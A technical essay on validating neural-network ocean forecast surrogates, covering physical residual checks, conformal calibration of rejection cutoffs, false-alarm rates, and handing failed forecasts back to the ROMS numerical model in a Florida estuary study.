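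A surrogate can fit geostrophic balance too closely because smoothing reduces the imbalance. The geostrophic formula is linear, so blurring the sea level and the currents by the same amount preserves the balance between them almost exactly. Blurring also removes many of the motions that break it. In the example eddy with currents of 0.5 m/s, the correct imbalance is 0.07 m/s. If a surrogate halves the strength of the eddy, the imbalance falls by three quarters, to under 0.02 m/s, and this error improves the forecast's score.

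Training on squared error encourages this, because a network that does not receive the winds as input averages out the motions they cause, leaving mostly the slow, balanced flow.

A user can test for smoothing by measuring the energy of the currents along with the imbalance. Wu and colleagues did this and found that OceanLight's kinetic energy was mostly closer to the satellite estimate than the other two networks' was, while GLONET's was too high. This is some evidence against heavy smoothing, but the satellite estimate is a weak reference. Satellites measure sea level, and the currents in such products come from the geostrophic formula, so a surrogate that lacked wind-driven currents could score better on both tests. The satellite maps are also smooth, with an effective resolution of about 200 km at middle latitudes according to Demol and colleagues.

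Zu and colleagues found a clear case of this second problem in Skyocean. Its sea level had about as much energy at short wavelengths as the gridded satellite maps, but much less than the data from SWOT, a newer satellite that measures sea level in wide strips at much finer resolution.

Skyocean had the largest imbalance despite this smoothing, so smoothing does not guarantee a good score. If a network smooths the sea level more than the currents, the sea-level slopes become too gentle to balance the currents and the imbalance grows. Smoothing improves the score only when it affects both fields about equally. Comparing the energy of each field with the reference model's output shows whether it does.

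## Setting the threshold that separates good from bad forecasts

The physical checks produce a number for every cell, column or region at every time step. To accept or reject a forecast, a user has to reduce these numbers to a single score and choose a cutoff for it. Xu and colleagues average the absolute volume residual over all cells and accept the forecast if the average is below a fixed cutoff. The average is easy to calculate, but a severe local failure can leave it almost unchanged.

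### Reducing a forecast to one score

The Florida grid has 898 × 598 = 537,004 columns. Suppose every column normally has a residual of the same size, and a fault multiplies it by 100 in 1,000 neighbouring columns around one inlet. The mean rises by

1,000 × 99 / 537,004 ≈ 0.18

or 18%, which is easy to mistake for the ordinary difference between a neap and a spring tide. If the fault lasts for only one of the 24 half-hourly steps and the score also averages over time, the mean rises by 0.8%.

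The table shows how other scores respond, as multiples of their usual values.

| Score | 1,000 neighbouring columns at 100 times the usual residual | One column at 100 times the usual residual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all columns | 1.18 | 1.0002 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 100 | 1 |
| Highest mean of any 50 × 50 block | 41 if one block contains them all, 11 if four blocks share them | 1.04 |
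| Maximum | 100 | 100 |

The 1,000 columns make up only 0.19% of the grid, so the 99.9th percentile detects them but the 99th does not. The block score also shows where the fault is.

The maximum residual over all cells catches any local failure, but a single noisy cell can push it over the threshold. In real data, the maximum also tends to come from the same few narrow inlets. If a residual of 10⁻³ m/s is normal in an inlet, the maximum will not reveal a residual of 10⁻⁴ m/s in the open bay, even if that is ten times the usual value there. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray et al., 2025) addresses this by dividing each cell's residual by the standard deviation of that cell's residuals over a set of test cases before taking the maximum.

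Dividing by the usual residual can go badly wrong where that residual is close to zero, as on land or in still water. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026), in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, measured a similar effect in simulated turbulence. They divided the error at each of 40,960 points by an estimate of the network's uncertainty there and used the largest ratio to set error bands. The bands had an average half-width of 3.8 when the divisor was smoothed over neighbouring points and kept above a minimum. Without the smoothing it was 84, and without either precaution it was about 200,000.

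Setting a separate cutoff for each block also causes too many false alarms. The Florida grid has about 215 blocks of 50 × 50 columns. If each block has a 5% chance of a false alarm, almost every forecast will have at least one. Applying a single cutoff to the highest block score avoids this.

### Choosing the forecasts that define normal

The developer also needs a baseline set of cases that shows how large the score normally is. The reference model's own output, processed like the training data, gives the residual floor. Gopakumar and colleagues suggest measuring the residual of one numerical simulation for this purpose. For an ocean model, that simulation has to include storms and spring tides.

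This baseline can be too strict. Suppose 95% of the reference model's 12-hour periods score below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s and a typical surrogate forecast scores 3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. Nearly every forecast then exceeds the threshold, and each of those forecasts does contain an error. But in water 5 m deep, a velocity mismatch of 6 mm/s between opposite faces of a 100 m cell is enough to cause a residual of 3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, and few users would reject a forecast for that.

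A cutoff based on the surrogate's own held-out forecasts flags forecasts that are unusual for that surrogate, but it is lenient when the surrogate is poor. Gopakumar and colleagues trained a good and a poor network on the same simple problem, a pulse that a steady flow carries along. The calibrated range contained about 90% of the residuals for both networks, but it was much wider for the poor one. A developer should therefore compare the cutoff with the floor. If the cutoff is ten times the floor, the surrogate violates the law substantially even when no forecast is flagged.

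A third option is to calibrate only on good forecasts. The developer first has to define "good", for example as a sea level within 20 cm of the reference model's everywhere. This tolerance depends on what the forecast is for, so it can't be derived from conservation laws. Developers usually have reference output for the held-out period, so they can sort the forecasts into good and bad and set the cutoff from the good ones. A 5% cutoff then flags 5% of good forecasts, and the developer can count how many of the bad ones it catches. If the baseline includes every forecast, the same procedure flags 5% of all forecasts.

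### Calibrating the cutoff from ranked scores

Conformal calibration turns a baseline into a cutoff with a known alarm rate. Wang and colleagues describe the version that most studies of surrogates use, which has five steps:

1. Fix the surrogate and the score.
2. Run the surrogate on n cases that played no part in its training, and calculate the score of each.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
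4. Choose the share of alarms, α, and take the score with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. Sound the alarm for any new case that scores above the cutoff.

With 199 held-out cases and a 5% alarm rate, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190. The cutoff is the 190th-lowest score, and nine of the held-out cases lie above it. A new forecast of the same kind brings the total to 200 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the cutoff only if its rank is 191 or higher, which is ten chances in 200, or 5%. This is true however the scores are distributed, even if a few are enormous.

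A lower alarm rate requires more cases to set the cutoff. A 5% rate needs at least 19 cases, a 1% rate 99 and a 0.1% rate 999. With 18 cases and a 5% rate, the formula sets the cutoff at the 19th score, which does not exist, so the cutoff is infinite by convention.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of cases the developer might have drawn. With 199 cases, the true alarm rate of any one cutoff will usually be between about 2% and 8%. With 1,999 cases, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

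The alarm rate doesn't measure how useful the score is. In the turbulence study, the bands contained the correct answer about as often as intended even when bad divisors had made them extremely wide. A random number, or a volume residual calculated without the minus sign, would also exceed its calibrated cutoff 5% of the time.

The alarm rate is an average over easy and hard conditions. If storms make up 10% of the forecasts, an overall rate of 5% could mean alarms in 32% of storm forecasts and 2% of the others. Separate cutoffs for storms, spring tides and calm periods would even out these rates, but each group would then need at least 19 cases of its own.

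### Using the physical residual as the score

Most work on conformal calibration scores forecasts by their field error, which requires the correct answer for every held-out case. Gopakumar and colleagues use the residual of the physical equation instead. The correct solution has a residual of zero whatever the starting state, so a developer can calibrate without running the reference model, by running the surrogate from many starting states and ranking the residuals.

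Their theorem states that

P(|r_new| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

where r_new is the residual of a new prediction and q is the cutoff from the ranked residuals. If q is 2 × 10⁻⁴ m/s and α is 5%, at least 95% of comparable new forecasts will have a volume residual no larger than 2 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. The theorem places no limit on how wrong their sea level or currents are. A surrogate that always predicts a flat, motionless sea satisfies it perfectly with a cutoff of zero, once the first step has passed. Gopakumar and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and say that converting the bound into one on the physical variables would need approximations or expensive sampling.

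They tested the method with a target of 95% on several equations, none of them for the ocean. They ran each network from starting states like those in its training data and from states outside that range.

| Simulated system | Residuals within the cutoff, familiar states | Residuals within the cutoff, unfamiliar states | Increase in field error for unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 95.5% | 95.4% | about 140 times |
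| Incompressible flow | 95.4% | 95.6% | about 35 times |
| Magnetised plasma | 95.5% | 95.7% | about 21 times |

Coverage stayed at the target even as the forecasts became far worse. The method requires calibration cases similar to the new ones, so the cutoff presumably rose with the residuals. Methods without calibration had much lower coverage. For incompressible flow with unfamiliar states, the error bars from an ensemble of networks contained only 31% of the outcomes. Conformal calibration on field errors also reached 95.5% coverage in that test, but it needed reference solutions.

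The study compares a separate cutoff for each cell with one cutoff for the whole forecast. In a one-dimensional test with a steepening wave, the whole-forecast bounds were 50 times wider than the single-cell bounds, because they have to contain the worst cell of nearly every forecast. Cell cutoffs help locate a fault, but they can't be used to decide whether to reject a forecast. With a 5% false-alarm rate per column, about 27,000 of the Florida grid's columns would exceed their own cutoffs in an ordinary forecast.

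A developer with two checks, such as volume and heat, also has to decide how to combine them. If failing either check is enough to reject a forecast and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%, so each check should be set to 2.5%. Rejecting only forecasts that fail both checks keeps the combined rate at or below 5% even with each set to 5%, but it misses any error that violates only one law.

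Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses the residual differently, to obtain a guarantee on the field error. The score is

s = |y − f| / (1 + λ|R|)

where y is the correct value, f the prediction, R the residual and λ a constant. After calibration, each prediction gets an error band of half-width q(1 + λ|R|), which is wider where the physics is violated. A user could reject a forecast whose band is wider than the application tolerates. The method needs reference solutions again, and the widening helps only if large residuals tend to accompany large errors. The scale of λ also matters. With volume residuals of about 10⁻⁴ m/s, setting λ to 1 would change nothing, so an ocean version should first divide the residual by its usual size.

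### When new forecasts no longer resemble the old ones

The ranking argument assumes the new forecast was equally likely to be any one of the 200. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Forecasts started on successive days are not exchangeable, because they contain the same eddies. 199 daily forecasts cover only about half a year and amount to far fewer than 199 independent cases.

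Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) show a practical way to reduce the problem for neural weather forecasts in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated a forecast for the Nordic region on September 2021 and tested it on September 2022, so that the season was the same. For a global model, they calibrated on 2018 and tested on 2019, leaving out the last ten days of 2018 because those forecasts ran into the test year. They treated each complete forecast as one case and set separate bands for each lead time. In the Nordic test, the bands had about the intended coverage and widened as errors accumulated during the rollout.

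The same procedure would suit a ten-day ocean forecast, but it gives no cutoff for lead times beyond those in the calibration set. Climate surrogates have far too few cases for it. Samudra 2's test period of about eight years provides only one case for an eight-year rollout, whereas a 5% alarm rate requires 19.

Calibrating on early steps and applying the cutoff to later ones is risky, as Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, show for surrogates of partial differential equations. They measure the change between two times by the total variation distance d, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a field that drifts steadily at p independent points,

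d = 2Φ(δ√(2p)/2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the drift in standard deviations. The guaranteed coverage falls by nearly d. If a single point drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, d is 0.06 and a 95% guarantee drops to about 89%. With 100 points it drops to about 43%, and with 1,000 points nothing remains. Real ocean cells are correlated with their neighbours, so the effective number of points is smaller than the number of cells. These figures are also worst cases, and actual coverage may be much better.

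A physical check has an advantage here because it reduces the field to one number, the residual, and the theorem of Gopakumar and colleagues requires only that the residuals be exchangeable. If the ocean warms slightly but the surrogate conserves water as well as before, the volume cutoff stays valid. A change in the residuals invalidates it. For example, if currents strengthen and raise the residual floor, the check produces false alarms. If a surrogate blurs its eddies during a rollout, its residuals may be smaller than those in the calibration set, and the check then raises no alarm.

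Stiller and colleagues also test a remedy that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new one. On synthetic equations and three sets of measurements, including temperatures in Lake Maggiore as the seasons changed, it was the only method that consistently reached its 90% target. Where the new cases differed too much from the calibration cases, it returned infinitely wide bands. An alarm with an infinite cutoff can never reject a forecast, so it provides no check. The method's guarantee holds only for linear equations with certain distributions of starting states, and the equations of ocean circulation are nonlinear.

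A simpler remedy is to give recent cases more weight, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proposes. The weights must not depend on the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that well-chosen fixed weights make the method more robust to some kinds of drift and limit the loss of coverage. Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases. With 199 daily forecasts and weights that shrink by 1% for each day of age, the new forecast has about 1.2% of the total weight, and a 5% alarm rate is still possible. If the weights shrink by 10% a day, the new forecast has 10% of the total weight. Because this exceeds 5%, the cutoff becomes infinite.

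### A corrected theorem about chained predictions

Chin studied a chain of networks, similar to a rollout, in which one network predicts temperature and the next uses that temperature to predict how a solid deforms. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, included a theorem that bounded the loss of coverage in terms of how much the distribution of the inputs had changed. Chin withdrew the theorem in the corrected version because there are counterexamples in which coverage is arbitrarily poor even though that distribution does not change.

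Suppose the true temperature at an ocean site is 10 °C on half of the days and 12 °C on the other half, and the surrogate always predicts the wrong one. The predicted temperatures have the same distribution as the true ones, yet anything calculated from them is wrong every day. The corrected theorem therefore compares the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, which does change in this example.

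Chin also repeated the experiment with the first network's actual predictions as input to the second, and coverage fell from 84.9% to 26.7%. The earlier version had imitated upstream errors by adding random noise of the right size, which suggested that coverage would fall by 5.7 percentage points. Real errors, unlike random noise, extend over neighbouring points. The test modelled a solid instead of an ocean and used only 50 cases, but a drop of 58 points is too large to be chance. Developers of ocean surrogates should therefore calibrate on real rollouts of the intended length, because single steps from correct starting states, with or without added noise, can give a badly misleading cutoff.

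A changing climate is harder to handle because there are no held-out cases from the future. One option is to run the reference model under stronger warming and calibrate on that. Recalibrating the residual cutoff on the surrogate's own warm-climate runs takes little effort but can hide the problem, as the test with unfamiliar states showed. Keeping the old cutoff and counting the alarms is more informative. If forecasts are independent and the true alarm rate is 5%, the chance of 11 or more alarms in 100 forecasts is about 1%. A count that high suggests that either the surrogate or the floor has changed.

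### A rule of thumb or a calibrated cutoff

Xu and colleagues use a cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, a rule of thumb from oceanographers. Such a rule can be set without held-out cases. It is also the same for every surrogate, so a poor surrogate isn't held to a looser standard, and surrogates can be compared fairly if their grids and data processing match.

A fixed residual threshold is three times more lenient on a 300 m grid than on a 100 m grid, because the same velocity mismatch produces a smaller residual in wider cells. A calibrated cutoff automatically accounts for the grid, rounding and interpolation.

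The rule also has no known false-alarm rate. More than 99% of the Florida surrogate's results passed it, so a cutoff calibrated to flag 5% of the same results would be lower. Neither percentage shows which flagged forecasts were bad. A reasonable compromise is to calibrate the cutoff on good forecasts and use the residual floor as an independent check that the cutoff is not too lenient.

### How many alarms are right

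Even with a well-calibrated check, most alarms are false if bad forecasts are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 forecasts are bad, and the check catches 90% of the bad ones and falsely flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bad forecasts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends strongly on how common bad forecasts are. If 10% of forecasts are bad, two out of three alarms from the same check are correct. Hurricane conditions are rare in a surrogate's training data, so an alarm during a hurricane may deserve much more trust than one in calm weather, unless the storm also raises the residuals of good forecasts.

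A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms. If the check falsely flags 1% of good forecasts and catches 60 of the 100 bad ones, 38% of its alarms are correct (60 of 159), but it misses 40 bad forecasts instead of 10. The better cutoff depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with an unnecessary run of the numerical model.

Checking a forecast repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A 12-day forecast made of 24 12-hour pieces has 24 chances to fail. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each piece and independent results, 71% of good 12-day forecasts would trigger at least one alarm. Successive residuals are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but the developer should still calibrate the threshold on the highest of the 24 scores. Dividing the 5% among the pieces instead would give each a rate of about 0.2%, which requires at least 479 held-out cases.

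Requiring a second check to confirm an alarm can help more than tightening the first. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of bad forecasts and falsely flag 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 bad forecasts and 9,900 good ones, both checks flag 81 of the bad and only about 25 of the good, so about three in four alarms are correct. The mistakes may not be independent, however, since a storm that raises the volume residual even in good forecasts may also disturb geostrophic balance. The developer can measure this overlap by counting how many held-out good forecasts both checks flag.

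## Handing a failed forecast back to the numerical model

When a check rejects a forecast, the forecaster still needs another. The obvious substitute is the numerical model that the surrogate learned to imitate. If few forecasts fail, running that slow model only for the failures still saves most of the computing time. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of fallback in their Florida study.

### The Charlotte Harbor pipeline

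Charlotte Harbor is an estuary on Florida's southwest coast. The ROMS grid there has 898 by 598 columns and 12 layers, and its cells are 88 m wide on average. From a decade of half-hourly ROMS output, Xu and colleagues used 2011 for training and validation and 2012 for testing. Although ROMS also computes temperature and salinity, they limited the study to the tide, so the surrogate predicts only sea level and the three components of the current.

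The surrogate consists of two transformers with the same design. Each divides the grid into patches five cells wide and learns how the patches influence each other in space and time. For a 12-day forecast, the coarse network predicts the 12-hourly snapshots in one pass, and the fine network fills in the half-hourly states in 24. The 25 passes take 0.888 seconds each, or 22.2 seconds in total, on one graphics processor. ROMS takes 9,908 seconds, about two and three-quarter hours, on 512 processor cores.

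The table gives the errors against ROMS for 2012.

| Variable | Mean absolute error, 12 hours | Mean absolute error, 12 days | Root-mean-square error, 12 hours | Root-mean-square error, 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, first horizontal component (cm/s) | 1.80 | 1.49 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Current, second horizontal component (cm/s) | 1.73 | 1.40 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Vertical velocity (mm/s) | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.357 | 0.261 |
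| Sea level (cm) | 4.58 | 4.79 | 7.25 | 7.74 |

The errors are about the same size at 12 days as at 12 hours, which would be surprising in a rollout. This is probably because both networks receive the correct sea level and currents along the open boundary for every snapshot they predict, so the right tide keeps entering the region. A real forecast would have to take those values from a larger model, whose errors would add to the surrogate's. The sea-level error is also not small for a quiet estuary, since a tide that rises and falls 0.3 m about its mean has a root-mean-square height of 21 cm, about three times the error.

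The pipeline runs the volume check after each surrogate forecast. If the forecast passes, the surrogate goes on to the next 12 hours. Otherwise, ROMS recomputes the forecast and the surrogate then resumes. The check takes negligible time.

Xu and colleagues tried six cutoffs for handing a forecast back to ROMS, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, the usual cutoff in oceanography, more than 99% of the results passed, and the pipeline, including any ROMS reruns, ran up to 275 times faster than ROMS alone. At the strictest cutoff it ran only 1.8 times faster. The headline speedup of 450 times applies only when no forecasts are handed back to ROMS.

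### How many forecasts went back to ROMS

Xu and colleagues do not state how much of the work returned to ROMS at each cutoff, but the published speeds imply it. If T_s is the surrogate's time, T_n is the numerical model's time and f is the share of the forecast that the numerical model has to compute, the speed-up is

S = T_n / (T_s + f T_n)

and therefore

f = 1/S − T_s/T_n

If ROMS takes the same time for every simulated hour, the fraction of the computation handed back to it is f ≈ 1/S − T_s/T_n, where S is the speed-up and T_s and T_n are the running times of the surrogate and ROMS. T_s/T_n is 22.2/9,908, or 0.0022. At the strictest cutoff, the speed-up of 1.8 gives f ≈ 0.556 − 0.002, or about 55%. A speed-up of 275 gives f ≈ 0.0036 − 0.0022, or about 0.14%.

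The test year, 2012, contained 720 separate 12-hour forecasts, and 0.14% of 720 is one. Rejecting a single forecast that year would produce a speed-up of almost exactly 275. At the strictest cutoff, about 400 forecasts would have failed.

So about 400 forecasts had an average residual between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, and only one was higher. That range is narrow for a year with spring and neap tides and both calm and windy weather, which suggests that most of the residual comes from something that hardly changes between forecasts. Interpolating velocities to the cell centres and back would produce this, and so would steady noise in the network's output. If the interpolation is responsible, the strictest cutoff lies at the edge of the residual floor, and ROMS recomputed more than half of the year because of errors that its own saved fields share.

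The residual is also puzzlingly small, at about a tenth of the 3 × 10⁻³ m/s that independent velocity errors would produce in the 100 m example cell. This may be because the network's errors vary smoothly and mostly cancel between opposite faces.

Land cells may be another. *CoastalBench* gives the region's area as about 800 square kilometres, but 537,004 columns averaging 88 m wide would cover more than 4,000. If 800 is the area of water, about four-fifths of the grid is land. Counting land cells as zeros would then make the average residual several times smaller than the average over water alone. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they left out the land, or how they converted their residual from cubic metres per second to metres per second, the unit of their cutoffs.

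The study does not measure the residual floor, which would show how much of the residual comes from data processing. It also does not compare the field errors of rejected and accepted forecasts, so readers cannot tell whether the 400 forecasts that failed the strictest cutoff were less accurate than the 320 that passed.

Xu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with larger patches, whose sea-level errors were about twice as large (14 and 16 cm instead of 7 cm). They do not report how often those versions passed the check. If they had passed just as often, the check would be a poor guide to accuracy in this estuary.

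### What a fallback costs

The formula also shows how quickly fallback consumes a surrogate's advantage. The table uses the Florida timings.

| Share of the forecast that ROMS computes | Speed-up over ROMS alone |
|---|---|
| None | 446 |
| 0.14% | 275 |
| 1% | 82 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9.8 |
| 55% | 1.8 |
| All | 0.998 |

If a fraction f of the forecasts goes back to ROMS, the speed-up can never exceed 1/f, however fast the network is. With 5% going back, a network ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 19 to just under 20. Reducing the number of failures or false alarms would then help much more. A cutoff calibrated to flag 5% of good forecasts reduces the speed-up as much as a surrogate that fails 5% of the time.

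Even if every forecast fails (last row), the pipeline takes only 0.2% longer than ROMS alone, because the surrogate runs are so short. The overhead would be larger if the check were slow or if each restart needed extra hours of simulation.

Waiting times vary widely, which the average speed-up does not show. ROMS needs about 413 seconds for 12 simulated hours, so one failure lengthens a 12-day forecast from 22 seconds to more than seven minutes. The Spatial Data Science Group, which built the Florida surrogate, presents it as a tool for real-time forecasting in rapid disaster response. Several 12-hour forecasts in a row are most likely to fail during a hurricane, and if all 24 fail, the forecaster waits as long as with ROMS alone. Running ROMS at short notice also requires either keeping processor cores idle or interrupting other work.

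For large ensembles, the average time per forecast matters more than the delay to any single forecast. Running 10,000 forecasts of 12 days would take ROMS more than three years on 512 cores, while the surrogate needs about two and a half days on one graphics processor. Sending 1% of the work back to ROMS adds about 11 days on the 512 cores. This still takes far less computing than running every forecast in ROMS, but ROMS accounts for most of it.

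The fallback could use a coarser numerical model. Doubling the width of the cells cuts the number of columns to a quarter and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the model runs about eight times faster. At a fallback rate of 5%, the speed-up would be about 118 instead of 19. But Xu and colleagues note that coarse ROMS runs lose accuracy in complicated coastal water, so the coarse run could be less accurate than the forecast it replaces.

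### Deciding with a running average

The Florida check tests each 12-hour forecast as a whole without considering earlier ones, so a surrogate that drifts slowly can pass every time. In *ANCHOR*, Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025) propose a trigger that takes earlier steps into account. They tested it on six standard equations, none of them for the ocean.

At each time step t, their method calculates how badly the network's output violates the governing equation. It divides the size of this residual by the size of the solution to get a relative residual r̂, and updates a running average η:

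η(t) = a r̂(t) + (1 − a) η(t − 1)

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older steps lose weight in the average. With a = 0.1, the average mostly reflects the last ten steps or so. The method does not need the correct solution to decide when to switch. When η exceeds a threshold, the numerical solver takes over for a fixed number of steps, such as ten, and then the network resumes.

The threshold falls with time as e^(−γt), where γ is a constant the user chooses. All six test problems lose energy to friction or diffusion, so their solutions fade, and Roy and colleagues found that a fixed threshold triggered the solver too late. In a one-dimensional flow test, for example, the error reached higher peaks with a fixed threshold of 0.12 than with the falling threshold.

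The table shows one run of each test problem, with times in seconds. The last column is the reduction in the largest error compared with the network alone.

| Test problem | Solver alone | Network alone | ANCHOR | Speed-up over solver | Reduction in peak error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, 1D | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 35% to 76%, depending on γ |
| Burgers' equation, 2D | 7.86 | 0.139 | 4.84 | 1.6 | about 80% |
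| Allen–Cahn equation, 2D | 3.22 | 0.075 | 1.04 | 3.1 | about 33% |
| Cahn–Hilliard equation, 2D | 12.4 | 0.375 | 8.87 | 1.4 | about 75% |
| Navier–Stokes equations, 2D | 1,488 | 0.896 | 817 | 1.8 | about 67% |
| Heat conduction, 3D | 2.74 | 0.178 | 1.08 | 2.5 | about 55% |

Burgers' equation is a simplified model of fluid flow, and the Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations describe materials that separate into two phases. The Navier–Stokes test, which simulates a swirling two-dimensional fluid, is the closest to an ocean. In that test, the network ran about 1,700 times faster than the solver on its own, but only 1.8 times faster with the fallback.

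The run took 55% as long as the solver alone, which is more than the solver calls would explain. At the setting used for this test, the run called the solver twice. If each call had lasted ten steps, the solver would have computed 20 of the 150 steps, or 13%. Either the calls lasted longer, or switching and checking took far more than the 0.1 seconds that Roy and colleagues list for the error estimate. They do say that calculating the residual adds considerable computation for the more complex equations.

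Lowering the threshold faster improves accuracy but requires more solver calls. For the Allen–Cahn problem, raising γ from 1 to 20 increased the number of calls from one to eight and the error reduction from 13% to 57%.

#### How much the running average reveals

To support the trigger, Roy and colleagues report that the correlation over time between η and the true error was usually above 0.95 when a was well chosen. In one example, the correlation with the error was 0.74 for the residual of each single step, 0.91 for the relative residual, and 0.997 for the running average.

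The correlation shows that the alarm η grows along with the error within one run, but not that it is higher in bad runs than in good ones, which a user needs to know to decide which forecasts to reject. For the Navier–Stokes test a is 0.001, so after 150 steps the first residual still has 86% of its original weight, and η is almost a running total of all the residuals. A total of positive numbers can only rise. The error of a long rollout also tends to rise, and any two steadily rising curves are highly correlated.

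The threshold would also need changes for an ocean model. Its starting value is u₀ e^(−u₀), where u₀ is the largest value in the initial state, so it depends on the units. A current of 0.5 m/s gives 0.3, but the same current written as 50 cm/s gives about 10⁻²⁰, and the solver would run constantly. A threshold that keeps falling is also wrong for tides, which the Moon and Sun drive continually, because it would eventually call the solver at every opportunity even if the surrogate were as accurate as on the first day. For the Florida surrogate, a constant threshold or one that follows the spring–neap cycle would make more sense.

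#### Why the solver does not repair every error

In ANCHOR the solver does not go back and recompute the steps that caused the alarm. It continues from the network's flawed state and relies on the physics to damp the errors. Roy and colleagues analyse this for heat conduction in one dimension. Once the exact solver takes over, errors that vary from place to place shrink by a constant factor at each step:

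e(n + 1) ≤ (1 − λΔt) e(n)

where λ is the rate at which diffusion smooths out differences. But an error in the average temperature stays exactly as it was, because diffusion moves heat around without removing any.

If a surrogate has made the whole ocean 0.05 °C too warm, or the water level in a closed bay 10 cm too high, the numerical model will conserve the extra heat or water. Its budgets will close from that point on, so the forecast will pass the check even though it is still wrong.

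The same analysis shows that one residual can correspond to very different errors. With a steady residual, the part of the error that varies from place to place levels off at roughly the residual divided by λ, the rate at which natural processes remove it. If a surrogate wrongly warms a body of water by 0.001 °C a year, the error stays near 0.001 °C when natural processes remove it within a year, but grows to about 0.1 °C when they take a century. A residual cutoff that suits a shallow bay is therefore far too loose for the deep ocean, where errors last much longer.

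The design of the network also mattered. Roy and colleagues used networks that learn the state's rate of change and leave the time-stepping to a standard formula. When they instead used networks that predict the next state directly, the solver calls reduced the error but did not keep it bounded. Samudra and the Florida surrogate both predict states directly, so occasional corrections may not be enough to limit their errors in a long rollout.

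### Starting the numerical model from a surrogate's state

Xu and colleagues recompute a failed 12-hour forecast with ROMS, which is safer than continuing from the forecast's last state. ROMS still needs an initial state, and the natural candidate is the coarse network's 12-hourly snapshot, but they do not say which state they used. If they used the snapshot, any error in it would carry over into the ROMS run. Later snapshots would also keep their errors unless the coarse network were rerun from the corrected state.

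A surrogate's snapshot lacks much of what ROMS needs. The Florida surrogate does not predict temperature or salinity, which ROMS uses to calculate density and hence pressure. In an estuary with three rivers, fresh water flows out over salty water and drives its own currents. A forecaster could take both fields from the last full ROMS run, but by the end of a 12-day forecast they would be 12 days old, and the boundary between fresh and salty water would have moved. ROMS also tracks turbulence, which the surrogate doesn't predict.

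The surrogate predicts its variables at the centres of the cells, but ROMS needs the currents on the faces. Interpolating the currents back to the faces leaves them inconsistent with the sea level, and the mismatch generates waves in ROMS. In water 5 m deep, these waves travel at 7 m/s and cross a 100 m cell in about 14 seconds. With a residual of 3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, the surface would shift by only about 4 mm before the waves carried the disturbance away. The cell-by-cell noise therefore probably does little harm in the Florida case, but an error that extends over the whole bay would take much longer to disappear.

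The usual remedy is to start the numerical model early and discard the first part of the run, when the model is still adjusting. If each failed 12-hour forecast needs another 12 hours of adjustment, ROMS has to simulate twice as many hours, and at a 5% failure rate the speed-up drops from 19 to about 10.

The safest choice is to restart ROMS from the beginning of the forecast, where a full ROMS state usually exists with every variable on its proper grid. If failures are equally likely at any point in a 12-day forecast, ROMS has to compute an average of 12.5 of the 24 pieces to replace a failed one. The single failure in the 2012 test would then lower the average speed-up from 275 to about 50. That slowdown is reasonable if failures stay this rare, because it avoids all the problems of starting ROMS from a surrogate's state.

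The gap is wider for a climate surrogate. Starting OM4 from Samudra's coarse five-day means would require inventing the eddies and fine layers they lack, and OM4 took about 17 years to settle even from its own starting state. Rerunning a few decades from a saved OM4 state is possible, but handing over to OM4 for a single bad step is not practical.

### Checking the inputs instead of the output

A residual can be computed only after the surrogate has produced a forecast. Another approach is to compare the surrogate's inputs with its training data to decide whether it should make the forecast at all. The best evidence on this approach comes from atmospheric research with hybrid climate models, in which a neural network does only part of the calculation.

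Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, used a neural network to correct a coarse atmospheric model's errors in each column of air. When the network also corrected the winds, the simulation crashed after 38 days. The corrections had pushed the model into states outside the network's training data, where its corrections were worse.

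One study added a novelty detector that switches the network off in any column that differs too much from the training data. The detector compares the column's temperature and humidity profile with stored training examples and calculates a similarity score. If the score is lower than that of the least typical training column, the original model runs there without the network's correction.

The simulation then ran for the full year. With the detector that used both temperature and humidity, the error in time-averaged temperature about 1.5 km above the ground was 1.53 °C, compared with 2.09 °C for the coarse model without a network. The rainfall error was 1.24 mm a day, compared with 1.78 mm. The detector switched off the network in 50.7% of the columns. It was built so that it would flag none of the training data, so either the simulation had moved far from that data or the detector's boundary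 was too tight.

A simpler detector applied a range check to the network's inputs, flagging a column if any temperature fell outside the range in the training data. The run with this detector did not crash, but its temperature error was 5.15 °C, more than twice that of the model without a network. A range check misses impossible profiles whose individual values are all within range.

Novelty detection did not help a network that was already stable. In the version that corrected only temperature and humidity, adding the detector raised the temperature error slightly, from 1.86 to 1.97 °C. The detector removed some useful corrections.

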